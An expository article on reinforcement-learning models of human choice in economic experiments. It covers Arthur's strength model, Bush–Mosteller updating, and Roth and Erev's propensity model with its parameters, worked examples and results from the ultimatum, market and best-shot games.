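# How people learn from payoffs in economic experiments: Arthur's strengths, Erev–Roth propensities and experience-weighted attraction

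## Repeated choice with feedback: the background

Experimental economists often have people make the same decision repeatedly for money and tell them after every round what they have earned. People's behaviour changes gradually with experience. Models of this change assign each available action a number, raise or lower it in response to payoffs, and use a formula to turn the numbers into the chance of each action in the next round. W. Brian Arthur called this number a strength, Roth and Erev (1995), in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games*, called it a propensity, and Camerer and Ho (1999), in *Experience-weighted Attraction Learning in Normal Form Games*, called it an attraction. Duffy (2006), in *Agent-Based Models and Human Subject Experiments*, places Arthur among the first economists to calibrate such a model on human data. The models differ in which payoffs change the numbers (only those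 a person has earned, or also those that other actions would have earned) and in how quickly the influence of past payoffs fades. Their vocabulary comes from game theory, and their main assumptions come from the psychology of animal learning.

### The experiments and the games

In a typical session, the participants, often students, sit at networked computers, read the rules and then play ten to several hundred rounds. In the experiments that Roth and Erev set out to explain, each person played only ten rounds, in one fixed role and against a different opponent every time. This let people gain experience of the game while keeping each round a one-off encounter. *Comparing Learning Models With Ideal Micro Experimental Data Sets* draws on longer sessions, in which people played 60 rounds of a game with two actions per player, against either one fixed opponent or a randomly chosen one. For *Predicting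 How People Play Games*, Erev and Roth (1998) gathered all the experiments they could find that ran for 100 rounds or more on one type of game. Some tasks have no opponent. In an experiment by Bereby-Meyer and Erev that Duffy describes, people chose repeatedly between two options, one of which succeeded with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3.

Matching pennies is the simplest game in which to fix the terms. Two players each pick A or B at the same moment. One wins if the choices match, the other if they differ. The economist Jack Ochs ran a version in which one of the prizes varied, with these payoffs (Player 1's comes first in each cell):

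| | Player 2 picks A | Player 2 picks B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 picks A | x, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Player 1 picks B | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

A strategy is a complete plan for playing the game. In this game it is a single action, but in a bargaining game it would have to include a reply to every possible offer. A player's payoff is what they earn in a round, and the forgone payoff is what the other action would have earned in that round. For example, if x is 4, Player 1 picks B and Player 2 picks A, then Player 1's payoff is 0 and the forgone payoff is 4.

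Player 1 can work out that 4 only by knowing the payoff table and seeing Player 2's choice. Some experiments withhold one or the other. Reinforcement learning, in which people learn only from the payoffs their own chosen actions have earned, requires neither, but fictitious play (best-responding to the past frequencies of the opponent's actions) requires at least a record of what the opponent did. Roth and Erev required the learning rules in their own models to depend only on what the players could observe.

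A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing alone. No cell of the table is an equilibrium, because the player who earns 0 would gain by switching. The game does have an equilibrium in mixed strategies, where each player chooses at random with fixed probabilities. Let q be the probability that Player 2 picks A. Player 1 then earns qx on average from A and 1 − q from B, and is willing to randomise only if the two are equal, so q = 1/(1 + x). The same calculation for Player 2 shows that Player 1 picks A with probability one half, whatever x is.

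Ochs used x = 1, 4 and 9. In equilibrium, Player 2's probability of A therefore falls from 0.5 to 0.2 to 0.1 as Player 1's prize grows, while Player 1's own probabilities stay the same. This is an odd prediction about people, and it is also static, with the same probabilities in round 1 as in round 200. Payoffs also give players little reason to stay at the equilibrium. Both actions earn the same on average there, so a player who drifts away from the equilibrium mixture loses nothing until the opponent reacts. Erev and Roth collected games of this type, which have a unique equilibrium in mixed strategies.

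### Two regularities from psychology

Roth and Erev trace the law of effect back at least to work that the psychologist Edward Thorndike published in 1898. Thorndike stated the law in full in *Animal Intelligence* (1911). Of the several responses an animal makes to a situation, those that bring satisfaction become more firmly connected with the situation and more likely to recur, and those that bring discomfort become less so. He adds, "The greater the satisfaction or discomfort, the greater the strengthening or weakening". Economists can substitute monetary payoffs for satisfaction and discomfort. The law then gives the direction of a learning curve, the plot of how often people choose an action against the number of rounds played. The curve rises for actions that pay well and falls for the others.

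Thorndike held that satisfaction has to come soon after a response to strengthen it. A cat would quickly learn to escape from a box by turning a button if the door opened one second later, but would almost certainly never learn if the delay were five hundred seconds. Laboratory games easily meet this condition, since the payoff appears within moments. It is harder to tell whether a payoff in a game is satisfying. Thorndike could distinguish satisfaction from discomfort by watching whether the animal tried to avoid a state of affairs, but a payoff of 1 may please someone who expected 0 and annoy someone who expected 4. A model therefore needs a dividing line between satisfying and unsatisfying payoffs, and the formulas below are sensitive to where that line falls.

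The power law of practice concerns the shape of the curve. Roth and Erev date it to Blackburn (1936), in *The acquisition of skill*, an analysis of learning curves for Britain's Industrial Health Research Board. In its usual form it relates the time T that a task takes to the number of times P a person has practised it:

T = aP^(−b)

where a and b are positive constants. With a = 10 seconds and b = 0.5, the task takes 10 seconds on the first attempt, 5 on the fourth, 2.5 on the sixteenth and 1.25 on the sixty-fourth. Each halving costs four times as much practice as the one before. Roth and Erev carry over only the general shape, from the speed of a skilled task to the probability of a choice: learning curves start steep and then flatten.

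The exact form of the law has not held up so well. Evans, Brown and colleagues argue in *Refining the Law of Practice* that the power curve was an artefact of averaging over participants, and that an exponential curve describes each participant better. Under an exponential law, every repetition removes the same fraction of the remaining improvement. Under a power law, that fraction shrinks with practice, so that with b = 0.5 the second attempt is 29 per cent faster than the first, but attempt 101 is only half a per cent faster than attempt 100. Evans and colleagues also point to cases in which improvement does not slow steadily, and they propose a curve that allows for a slow start. "Steep, then flat" is still a rough description of most learning, but it gives weaker support than a power law would to a model in which experience itself makes people slower to change.

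### The Bush–Mosteller rule

Before economists took an interest, mathematical psychologists had a learning model that changed the probabilities of responses directly, without deriving them from stored numbers. Bush and Mosteller (1953), in *A Stochastic Model with Applications to Learning*, applied it to rats in a T-shaped maze, dogs learning to avoid something unpleasant, and people in verbal learning and two-choice tasks. Flood (1952), in *On Stochastic Learning Theory*, explains that the next probabilities depend on the current probabilities, the response just made, and the event that followed it.

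The dependence is linear. In a simple version, if p(t) is the probability of the action a person has just taken and the result was good, then

p(t + 1) = p(t) + θ[1 − p(t)]

and if the result was bad,

p(t + 1) = p(t) − θp(t)

with the other actions' probabilities adjusted so that everything still sums to one. The learning rate θ lies between 0 and 1, and a fuller version allows it to differ between good and bad results. A reward closes a fixed fraction of the gap to certainty. With θ = 0.1, a reward lifts a probability of 0.5 to 0.55, and a second reward lifts it to 0.595.

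The second step is smaller than the first, so an unbroken run of rewards does produce a curve that flattens. The curve is exponential, because each reward removes a tenth of the remaining distance to 1. But the steps shrink only because the probability is getting closer to 1. If two people both have a probability of 0.5, one in round 2 and the other in round 200 after mixed results, the same reward moves both to 0.55. The rule keeps no record of the past except the current probability. Roth and Erev report that Bush and Mosteller called this property "independence of path".

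Under the Bush–Mosteller model, an option that succeeds seven times in ten still loses the same fraction of its probability each time it fails, however long the person has been choosing. Roth and Erev note that choice under this model therefore cannot settle on a single action when the action that would have been best in hindsight keeps changing from trial to trial, even if one action is better on average throughout.

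A model in which learning slows with experience needs some record of how much experience there has been, and a number for each action can supply it. If the numbers are running totals of payoffs, they grow, and one more payoff makes less and less difference to their ratio. (Arthur's model rescales the strengths to a preset sum every round; in the version calibrated on human data that sum is constant, which keeps the pace of learning constant too.)

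### From numbers to probabilities

Two choice rules are commonly used to convert the actions' numbers into probabilities. The proportional rule divides each action's number by the sum of the numbers for all actions. The logit rule makes each action's probability proportional to exp(λ × the action's number), where λ measures payoff sensitivity. At λ = 0 every action is equally likely, and as λ grows the probability of choosing the action with the highest number approaches 1.

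Let the numbers for two actions be 3 and 1. The proportional rule gives the better action 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. The logit rule with λ = 1 gives it exp(3)/[exp(3) + exp(1)] = 20.09/22.80, or about 0.88. The rules part company when the numbers shift:

| Numbers for the two actions | Probability of the first, proportional rule | Probability of the first, logit rule (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 1 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
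| 13 and 11 (10 added to both) | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| 6 and 2 (both doubled) | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| 3 and −1 | meaningless: 3/2 | 0.98 |

The proportional rule's probabilities depend on the ratios between the numbers, and the logit rule's depend on the differences. Adding a constant to every number therefore changes only the proportional rule's probabilities, and doubling every number changes only the logit rule's. If neither kind of change affected a rule for two actions, its probabilities could depend only on which number is larger, so a modeller who wants the size of the difference to matter has to give up one of these properties. Negative numbers are a problem only for the proportional rule, which can produce probabilities above one or below zero. Roth and Erev's model avoids this by subtracting the smallest possible payoff from every payoff, so that no propensity can become negative.

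Breitmoser (2018), in *The axiomatic foundation of logit*, derives the logit formula from a short list of assumptions, one of which is that adding a constant to every option's value makes no difference. Adding a constant to every *payoff* can still change the logit probabilities, depending on how the values are calculated. Suppose each option's value is the running total of the payoffs earned from it, and a person has chosen A ten times and B twice. An extra 1 on every payoff adds 10 to A's total and 2 to B's, so the difference between them changes by 8 and the probabilities change too. The probabilities would stay the same if the values were averages of payoffs, or if every option's total included its payoff in every round, whether or not the person chose it. Erev, Bereby-Meyer and Roth (1999), in *The effect of adding a constant to all payoffs*, found that such a constant changes how people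 learn in simple decision tasks, so a model of human behaviour is not clearly better for being unaffected by it.

### Scoring a model

One of the two usual measures of how well a model fits is the mean squared deviation. A researcher takes the share of people who chose A in each block of rounds, subtracts the share the model predicts, squares the differences and averages them. A lower score means a better fit. If the model predicts 0.6 and 0.7 for two blocks and the data show 0.5 and 0.7, the score is (0.01 + 0)/2 = 0.005.

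To calculate the log likelihood, the researcher takes the logarithm of the probability that the model gave beforehand to each choice a person made, and adds these up. Suppose a player chooses A, A and then B, and the model had put the probability of A at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. The log likelihood is ln 0.5 + ln 0.6 + ln 0.3, about −2.41. Higher (less negative) is better, so this model does worse than one that always gives A and B equal probability, which would score 3 × ln 0.5, about −2.08. The last round lowers the score most, because the model gave B a probability of only 0.3. If a model gives probability zero to a choice that a person then makes, its log likelihood is minus infinity.

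The two measures are often used for different tests. Arthur, and later Erev and Roth, simulated players from the start of the experiment to the end and compared their path with that of the human players, so early errors could compound. Researchers usually use log likelihood to score forecasts made one round ahead from the person's actual history. That is an easier task in one respect, because a model can score well by predicting that people will repeat their last choice, even if it is wrong about where play is heading. Some disagreements over which learning model fits best arise partly from this choice of measure.

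Neither measure alone is a fair basis for comparing models of different sizes. Roth and Erev's model has a version with one adjustable parameter and a version with three, and the larger version becomes the smaller when its two extra parameters are set to zero. The larger version can therefore never fit worse on the data used to choose the parameters. Some of its advantage may be real and some may come from fitting noise in that data set, and the fit alone does not distinguish the two. Out-of-sample prediction helps to distinguish them, because a parameter that has only absorbed noise does not improve predictions on new data and usually makes them worse.

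Such a test is stronger when the data differ more from those used to estimate the parameters. Camerer and Ho estimated parameters on part of their data and predicted the rest, which guards against overfitting but tests the model only on the same games. Erev and Roth predicted each experiment with parameters estimated from the others, so they tested the model on games that had not been used to estimate those parameters.

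## Arthur's strength model

W. Brian Arthur asked whether a short algorithm could be tuned until its choices looked like people's. This was a more modest aim than that of Erev and Roth, who later predicted play in games they had not used to set their parameters. Arthur was responding to standard, or neoclassical, models, which give agents a well-defined problem and assume that they solve it. Economists who doubt this assumption speak of bounded rationality, meaning that people have limited information and limited powers of calculation, but the term doesn't specify what people do instead. Arthur (1991), in *Designing economic agents that act like human agents*, offered what he called a behavioural approach to bounded rationality. Arthur (1993), in *On designing economic agents that behave like human agents*, set out the plan more fully. An economist would set a learning algorithm's parameters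 with data from psychological experiments, then replace the perfectly rational agents in an economic model with these "calibrated agents".

Duffy quotes the economist Robert Lucas, who asked in 1986 for a general way to tell which problems suit models of adaptive behaviour and which suit equilibrium models. A practical way to find out is to give calibrated agents a problem and see whether they reach the solution that rational agents would choose at once, and how many rounds they need.

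Arthur worked with the simplest kind of repeated choice, the N-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A person faces N options with unknown payoffs, picks one each round, and learns about an option only by trying it.

### The algorithm

In Duffy's description, each action begins with a strength, and every round then has three steps:

1. The agent chooses an action at random, using the proportional rule.
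2. The agent adds the payoff, which is never negative, to the strength of the chosen action. The other strengths stay as they are.
3. The agent multiplies all the strengths by a common factor, so that they sum to a value fixed in advance, C × t^ν, where t is the number of the round and C and ν are the model's two parameters.

Without the third step, the algorithm would work like an urn of coloured balls. Someone draws a ball, puts it back, and adds balls of the same colour equal in number to the payoff. The third step keeps the urn at a chosen size. Arthur wrote several papers on urn schemes in the 1980s with Yu. M. Ermoliev and Yu. M. Kaniovski (listed in his *Publications*).

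Take two actions with strengths of 10 each, and let C = 20 and ν = 0, so that the strengths must always sum to 20. The agent first chooses A, which pays 5, and then B, which also pays 5:

| | Strength of A | Strength of B | Probability of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10 | 10 | 0.50 |
| A pays 5 | 15 | 10 | 0.60 |
| Rescaled to 20 | 12 | 8 | 0.60 |
| B pays 5 | 12 | 13 | 0.48 |
| Rescaled to 20 | 9.6 | 10.4 | 0.48 |

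Rescaling keeps the ratio of the strengths the same, so it never changes the current probabilities, but it does change how much the next payoff counts. In this example, A and B have earned the same amount, but B ends up with the higher strength because the agent scaled down A's payoff once before B's arrived. If the strengths had simply accumulated, as in the basic version of Roth and Erev's model, both would be 15 and the agent would be equally likely to choose either action.

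A little algebra shows what kind of rule this is. Let p be the probability of the chosen action and π its payoff, and keep ν = 0. The action's strength was pC and is now pC + π, out of a total of C + π. Its new probability is therefore

(pC + π)/(C + π) = p + θ(1 − p), where θ = π/(C + π)

This is the Bush–Mosteller step for a good result, with a learning rate that depends on the payoff. In the example, θ is 5/25, or 0.2, so A's probability rises from 0.5 to 0.6, a fifth of the way to 1. Bush and Mosteller's rule also lowers an action's probability after a bad result. In Arthur's model, an action becomes less likely only when another action earns something. A payoff of zero changes nothing, and even a disappointing positive payoff makes the chosen action a little more likely.

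### What the two parameters do

When payoffs are small relative to C, θ is close to π/C, so Duffy can give the speed of learning as 1/C. A larger C also makes memory longer, because each payoff of 5 multiplies the weight of everything before it by C/(C + 5). After ten such payoffs, the starting strengths keep 11 per cent of their original weight if C = 20 and 78 per cent if C = 200.

The other parameter, ν, lets the speed change over time. In round t the strengths sum to C × t^ν, and a payoff therefore closes a fraction π/(C × t^ν + π) of the gap to certainty. For C = 20 and a payoff of 5:

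| | Round 1 | Round 10 | Round 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ν = 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| ν = 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| ν = 1 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.002 |

If ν is above zero, learning slows as the total grows. If ν is zero, t^ν is always 1 and the total stays at C, so a payoff in round 100 changes the action's probability as much as the same payoff would in round 1, starting from the same probability. Ten payoffs of 5 in a row for one action raise its probability from 0.5 to 0.95 when ν = 0, but only to 0.75 when ν = 1.

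Slower learning is a disadvantage if the task changes. If the payoffs of two options swap after a hundred rounds, an agent with ν = 1 that had found the better option will hardly react, whereas an agent with ν = 0 will start to switch at once. This matters in games, where the payoff to each action changes whenever the opponent's behaviour does.

### Tuning the algorithm to Robillard's data

Arthur set C and ν using data from a two-armed bandit experiment that Laval Robillard ran in 1952–53 and Bush and Mosteller reported in their 1955 book, *Stochastic Models for Learning*. It was a laboratory experiment, though later papers sometimes call it field evidence. The treatments differed in what the two arms paid. According to Duffy, Arthur simulated the algorithm for different combinations of C and ν and chose the one with the smallest sum of squared errors between the simulations and the human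 data across all the treatments.

The calibrated value of ν was zero. Duffy reports that the calibrated model tracked the human data "rather well" in every treatment Arthur examined. Arthur wrote that the algorithm appeared to replicate human learning to a high degree, and that it reproduced several "stylized facts", regularities that psychologists had found across many learning experiments.

Arthur used the same two parameter values for every treatment, so the simulated treatments could differ only because of their payoffs and chance. This makes the fit more impressive than if he had tuned the model to each treatment separately. But he chose those values using the same data he then used to judge the fit. The fit therefore shows that a two-parameter rule can describe Robillard's participants, but not how well it would predict other people's choices. The participants also had no opponents,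 so the results are only indirect evidence about how people learn in games.

When ν is zero, equal payoffs always have the same θ. This fits the exponential curves that Evans and colleagues found for individual learners better than it fits the power law of practice. Robillard's participants seem to have responded to payoffs late in the experiment much as they did at the start.

The value of C is harder to apply in other settings, because C is measured in the same units as the payoffs. If an experimenter records earnings in cents instead of dollars, every payoff becomes a hundred times larger, and C must grow a hundredfold to leave the predictions unchanged. Anyone who moves a calibrated agent from Robillard's task into a market model therefore has to decide how much profit is equivalent to one laboratory payoff, which cannot be determined from the bandit data. The formula also implies that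 people learn faster when the stakes rise and C stays fixed. In the example, doubling the payoff of 5 raises θ from 0.2 to 0.33.

Arthur's data were almost forty years old. He would have preferred newer experiments but wrote, in a passage Duffy quotes, that "these have gone out of fashion among psychologists". Economists have since run many. Banks, Olson and Porter, in *An Experimental Analysis of the Two-Armed Bandit Program*, compared a bandit task in which people should, in theory, always choose the option that looks better for the current round with one in which they should never do so.

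Newer data also point to a bias towards repeating the previous choice, which Arthur's strengths leave out. In *Strategies in the Multi-Armed Bandit* (2025), versions of familiar learning rules with this bias added gave the best fit for a majority of participants. The result held up with a new treatment and new participants. Arthur's agents tend to repeat a choice that has just paid, but only because the payoff has raised its strength. Two agents with the same strengths have the same choice probabilities, whatever each of them did last. In the same experiment, different rules fitted different people best, which a single pair of parameters cannot capture either.

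### How long learning takes, and where it leads

Arthur's 1993 paper then examines how likely calibrated agents are to reach the best option in the long run, and to reach Nash behaviour when they play against one another. It also considers the "characteristic learning time" of human adaptation in the economy. We can infer from the algorithm what this time must depend on.

Suppose there are two options, and p is now the probability of choosing A. With probability p the agent chooses A, and p rises by θ(1 − p). With probability 1 − p the agent chooses B, and p falls by θp. On average, then, p changes in one round by

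p(1 − p) × (average θ from A − average θ from B)

Suppose both options pay either 1 or nothing, C = 20, and the success rates are 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. A success gives a θ of 1/21, or about 0.048, so the bracket equals 0.4 × 0.048, or about 0.019. When p is 0.5, it rises by about half a percentage point per round on average. An agent who followed this average path would need about 115 rounds to raise p from 0.5 to 0.9. With success rates of 0.55 and 0.45, the same increase would take about 460 rounds.

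Learning takes proportionally longer as the gap between the options narrows. Few people make the same economic decision 460 times, and fewer still do so while the options stay the same. It is more reasonable to assume that people have already found the best option when they make the decision often and the options differ a lot. When the options are nearly equally good, people who have not yet learned which is best lose little.

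A smaller C would shorten the climb, which takes about 33 rounds in the easier task with C = 5. But every success, including one on the worse option, would then change the agent's choice probabilities much more, so a lucky streak on the worse option could make the agent much more likely to choose it. When learning speed is constant, the agent can even lock in to the worse option.

Apart from bad luck, the agent can also drift towards the worse option because θ rises less than in proportion to the payoff, which underweights large payoffs. Suppose A pays 5 every time and B pays 11 half the time and nothing otherwise, so that B averages 5.5. With C = 20, A's average θ is 0.2 and B's is half of 11/31, or 0.177, so the agent drifts towards A even though B pays more on average. With C = 200, the agent drifts towards B instead, but far more slowly. The direction in which a calibrated agent drifts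 therefore depends on the spread of the payoffs and on C, as well as on the average payoffs.

Arthur's later answer depended on how difficult the problem was. In *On Learning and Adaptation in the Economy* (1992), he argued that logical deduction from complete premises works for simple problems but breaks down beyond a "problem complexity boundary", where people reason by induction instead. In *Cognition* (2000), he pictured economic problems as an ocean, with tic-tac-toe near the surface, draughts below it and chess deeper still. He wrote that economists can safely assume people find the solution only in the top few inches.

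Arthur placed one real case at the boundary, that of Harold Zurcher, the maintenance superintendent of the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Zurcher had spent 20 years deciding when to replace engines, weighing the cost of maintenance against the risk of breakdowns. The economist John Rust used advanced mathematics to work out the optimal policy and found that Zurcher's decisions came reasonably close to it. Zurcher's problem had stayed much the same and he had practised it for a long time, conditions that would also favour a calibrated agent.

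Arthur moved to a different kind of agent for the deeper problems. It holds several hypotheses about its situation and acts on the one that currently seems most credible. A hypothesis gains or loses credibility depending on its record, much as an action gains strength, but the agent can also replace one that keeps failing with a new one. Agents in the strength model can't do the equivalent, because their list of actions never changes. Arthur and his colleagues built agents of the new kind for an artificial stock market at the Santa Fe Institute. Duffy observes that by then they seemed to have given up calibrating individual learning rules on experiments, and aimed instead for a simulated market that behaved, overall, like real ones.

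## Roth and Erev's propensity model

Alvin Roth and Ido Erev also used laboratory data, but from games instead of bandit problems. In each of the three games they studied, theory predicts that one player takes nearly everything. People quickly come close to this outcome in two of the games but stay far from it in the third. Roth and Erev asked whether one simple learning rule could reproduce both patterns.

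### The basic model

A player starts with a propensity for each strategy, q_k(1) for strategy k. If the player uses strategy k in round t and earns x, then

q_k(t + 1) = q_k(t) + x

and the other propensities stay as they were. Under the proportional rule, the chance of strategy k in round t is q_k(t)/S(t), where S(t) is the sum of the player's propensities. Roth and Erev trace this rule to a 1981 paper by Harley, who proposed it as an approximation to biological evolution.

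The ratios between the initial propensities determine the choice probabilities in round 1. The sum of the initial propensities, S(1), determines how much the first few payoffs count. Roth and Erev set S(1) at 10, the same order of magnitude as the payoffs in their games. They also tried 100, which slowed early learning but seemed to change nothing else.

A payoff of x closes a fraction x/(S(t) + x) of the gap between the strategy's probability and 1. The formula is the same as for Arthur's calibrated agents, except that S(t), which grows with every payoff, replaces the constant C. If S(1) = 10 and a player earns 5 in every round, the payoff closes 33 per cent of the gap in round 1, 8 per cent in round 11 and 1 per cent in round 101. The learning curve is steep at first and then flattens, as Roth and Erev wanted. Duffy notes that the growth of S(t) can also produce lock-in, because strategies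 that happen to pay well early on are then played more often.

A bargainer whose offer is refused does not find out which other offers would have been accepted. Roth and Erev therefore ruled out the form of fictitious play in which players observe each other's complete strategies.

### The cutoff, experimentation and forgetting

Roth and Erev added three parameters to the basic model, each of which changes its behaviour in the very long run. With all three set to zero, the model reduces to the basic one.

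When a strategy's probability falls below the cutoff μ, which Roth and Erev set at 0.01, the model reduces its propensity to zero and the player never uses it again. This keeps the predictions from depending on events too unlikely for anyone to observe. But it can also lock a player into a strategy that is always worse than another but still pays a little. Each time the player happens to choose that strategy, the payoff makes the same choice more likely next time, and a long enough run of repetitions can eliminate every alternative.

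The experimentation parameter ε has nearly the opposite effect. The chosen strategy receives only (1 − ε)x, and its neighbours share the remaining εx. Roth and Erev based this partly on research on generalisation, including a pigeon study, which found that rewarding one response also strengthens similar ones.

Their example comes from a bargaining game in which a proposer demands between 1 and 9 units out of 10. Suppose that all nine demands start with equal propensities, that S(1) = 10, and that ε = 0.05. The proposer demands 7 and the other player accepts:

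| Demand | Propensity before | Added | Propensity after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.11 | 6.65 | 7.76 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| 6 and 8 (each) | 1.11 | 0.175 | 1.29 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Each of the other six | 1.11 | 0 | 1.11 | 0.11 | 0.07 |

A single success more than quadruples the probability of demanding 7. With the same starting probability but a total propensity of 100, the success would raise it only to 0.17, and with a total of 1,000 only to 0.12. If the proposer goes on to demand 7 almost every time, ε still gives demands of 6 and 8 a probability of about ε/2, or 2.5 per cent, each. A demand of 9 is at the end of the scale and has only one neighbour, so it keeps the share that a demand of 10 would have received.

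The forgetting rate f limits how flat the learning curve can become. After each round the model multiplies every propensity by 1 − f. Like Arthur's rescaling, this leaves the current probabilities unchanged, but it puts a ceiling on the total. If p now stands for a player's average payoff per round, the total changes on average according to

S(t + 1) = (1 − f)[S(t) + p]

The total propensity S stops growing when the amount forgotten equals the amount earned, at S = (1 − f)p/f, or approximately p/f when f is small. With f = 0.001 and an average payoff of 5, the total levels off near 5,000. Learning then has a constant speed, as in Arthur's calibrated model, but it is very slow. A payoff of 5 closes only 0.1 per cent of the gap between the chosen action's probability and 1. The ceiling is irrelevant to a short experiment, since forgetting at this rate removes only about 1 per cent of the initial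 propensities over ten rounds.

### Three games with one-sided equilibria

The prediction that one player takes nearly everything comes from perfect equilibrium, a stricter version of Nash equilibrium. It requires every reply a player plans to be in that player's interest if the occasion arises, which excludes threats that the player would be worse off carrying out.

Two of the games come from *Bargaining and Market Behavior in Jerusalem, Ljubljana, Pittsburgh, and Tokyo* (Roth, Prasnikar and colleagues, 1991), which reports an experiment in Israel, Japan, the United States and Slovenia (then part of Yugoslavia). In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide 1,000 tokens and a responder accepts or rejects. If the responder rejects, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept even 5 tokens, the smallest unit, so in perfect equilibrium the proposer demands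 995 or 1,000. In the market game, several buyers, usually nine, each offer a price for an object that is worth 1,000 tokens to any of them and nothing to its single seller. The seller then accepts or rejects the highest offer. Competition among the buyers should drive the price to 995 or 1,000.

The best-shot game comes from Prasnikar and Roth's *Considerations of Fairness and Strategy* (1992). One player chooses how many units of a shared good to provide, and a second player, who knows that choice, then decides how many to provide. Both benefit from the larger of the two quantities, and each pays $0.82 for every unit they provide. The first unit is worth $1.00 to each player, the second $0.95, the third $0.90, the fourth $0.85 and the fifth $0.80. If the first mover provides nothing, the second mover does best by providing four units, earning $0.42 while the first mover earns $3.70. If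 the first mover provides anything, the second mover does best by providing nothing. In perfect equilibrium, the first mover therefore provides nothing and the second provides four units. In one condition, both players knew that they had the same payoff table, and in the other, each knew only their own payoffs.

By round 10 the market game had reached equilibrium in all four countries, with between almost 40 and more than 70 per cent of offers at the highest feasible prices. In the best-shot game the equilibrium outcome was by then the most common one in both conditions, and every first mover who knew both players' payoffs had learned to provide nothing. In the ultimatum game proposers did not approach a demand of 995 in any country. Their most common demand in round 1 was 500 in every country. By round 10 it was still 500 in the United States and Slovenia but had risen to 600 in Israel,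 while Japan had peaks at 550 and 600.

### What the simulations reproduced

The experiments did not produce enough data to estimate a propensity for every possible offer, so Roth and Erev simulated versions of the games with fewer choices. Ultimatum proposers chose a demand from 1 to 9, and responders chose the largest demand they would accept. Market buyers chose from eleven prices. In the best-shot game, first movers could provide 0, 2 or 4 units, and second movers had 27 strategies, one for each combination of replies to those three quantities. Roth and Erev estimated initial propensities from people's choices in the first two rounds and ran 100 simulations of each condition, rotating partners as in the experiments.

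The simulated market approached equilibrium in every country, but more slowly than the real one. In the version with experimentation and forgetting, the probability that a buyer bid the top price after ten rounds ranged from 8 per cent in the American simulations to 38 per cent in the Israeli ones. After 100 rounds, it was between 67 and 77 per cent. Because the experimenters had announced the market prices, every simulated buyer raised its propensity to bid a winning price, even when another buyer had bid it.

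In the best-shot simulations, first movers who knew both players' payoffs provided nothing 78 per cent of the time after ten rounds, compared with 52 per cent for those who knew only their own. The experimental data differ in the same direction. The simulated second movers fit the data less well when players knew only their own payoffs. They gave the equilibrium reply less than a fifth of the time, although the equilibrium outcome was by then the most common one among human players.

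The ultimatum simulations stayed far from equilibrium and diverged between countries. The table shows the same version of the model, with the sum to be divided scaled to 10. The earnings columns show each demand multiplied by the rate at which responders accepted it in the first two rounds, after Roth and Erev smoothed out irregularities in those rates.

| | Early demands of 5 | Early demands of 6 | Average earnings from 5 | Average earnings from 6 | Simulations with most common demand above 5, round 10 | Same, round 100 |
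|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel | 37% | 28% | 4.6 | 5.5 | 49% | 71% |
| Japan | 34% | 22% | 4.1 | 4.1 | 16% | 21% |
| United States | 50% | 28% | 4.0 | 4.4 | 10% | 32% |
| Slovenia | 60% | 20% | 4.1 | 4.9 | 1% | 5% |

The earnings help explain the divergence. Israeli proposers began with almost as many demands of 6 as of 5 and earned clearly more from 6, so demands of 6 soon became more common. Slovenian proposers also earned more from 6, but they began with three times as many demands of 5, and each success with 5 made them more likely to demand it again. Japanese proposers had nothing to gain by changing their demands. The match is weakest for Japan, since real Japanese proposers did raise their demands within ten rounds.

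### Why proposers learn faster than responders

A proposer earns nothing if the responder rejects a demand of 9, but earns 5 if the responder accepts a demand of 5. A responder who rejects a demand of 9 gives up only 1. Since propensities grow by the payoffs, the proposer's choice is reinforced much more strongly than the responder's. With equal initial propensities, S(1) = 10 and ε = 0.05, one accepted demand of 5 raises the proposer's probability of repeating it from 0.11 to 0.39. One accepted demand of 9 raises the responder's probability of again being willing to accept any demand from 0.11 to only 0.19.

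Responders also get less practice at deciding whether to accept high demands. A responder who would accept a demand of 9 and one who would accept no more than 5 earn the same when the proposer demands 5. Responders can learn to accept high demands only by facing them, and proposers soon stop making such demands. After that, responders have even less incentive to change.

The best-shot game has a similar imbalance, and its second movers also learn slowly, but its first movers have much worse alternatives than ultimatum proposers do. A first mover who pays for the good alone can make at most $0.42, so providing nothing earns more on average as long as second movers reply with four units more than about one time in nine. In the ultimatum game, a proposer who can count on getting 5 earns more on average by demanding 9 only if responders accept it more than five times in nine. First movers in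 the best-shot game can therefore keep providing nothing while second movers slowly learn to provide the good, but ultimatum proposers can't keep demanding 9 while responders slowly learn to accept it.

Cooper, Feltovich and colleagues (2003), in *Relative versus Absolute Speed of Adjustment in Strategic Environments*, tested this account by varying how much experience proposers and responders accumulated. Their experiment was the first in which the predicted learning by responders could be observed. Avrahami, Güth and colleagues (2013), in *Learning (not) to yield*, likewise link the direction of repeated ultimatum play (towards fairness or towards the equilibrium) to which side adapts.

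### Initial propensities and fairness

Roth and Erev took the first two rounds of a ten-round experiment as given and did not try to explain why people in different countries started differently. The starting point matters a great deal in the ultimatum game, where simulations with random initial propensities followed quite different paths from those that started from the data. One can reasonably object that much of the explanation was already in the data. Proposers may begin near an equal split because they think it fair, or because they expect responders to punish anything less.

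Roth and Erev replied that the success of such a simple model was informative. Their simulated players know nothing about the game and have no beliefs about anyone else. If the same learning rule can still describe the later rounds in different countries, people's knowledge and beliefs may affect play mainly through their first choices. The rule would not need separate versions for different countries or for players who know each other's payoffs. Roth and Erev called this reasoning "somewhat speculative" because it rested on only three kinds of game.

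The best-shot results strengthen Roth and Erev's case against a simple fairness explanation. The equilibrium there gives one player nearly nine times as much as the other, yet people reached it, and they did so faster when they knew how unequal it was. If people generally disliked unequal payoffs, that knowledge would have slowed them down. But this does not rule out fairness in the ultimatum game. In *Adaptive Learning versus Punishment in Ultimatum Bargaining*, Abbink, Bolton and colleagues designed an experiment to separate learning from punishment, and found patterns that learning alone could not explain but punishment could. Initial play also varied systematically across versions of the game and led to later differences. They concluded that a complete theory has to predict how people start.

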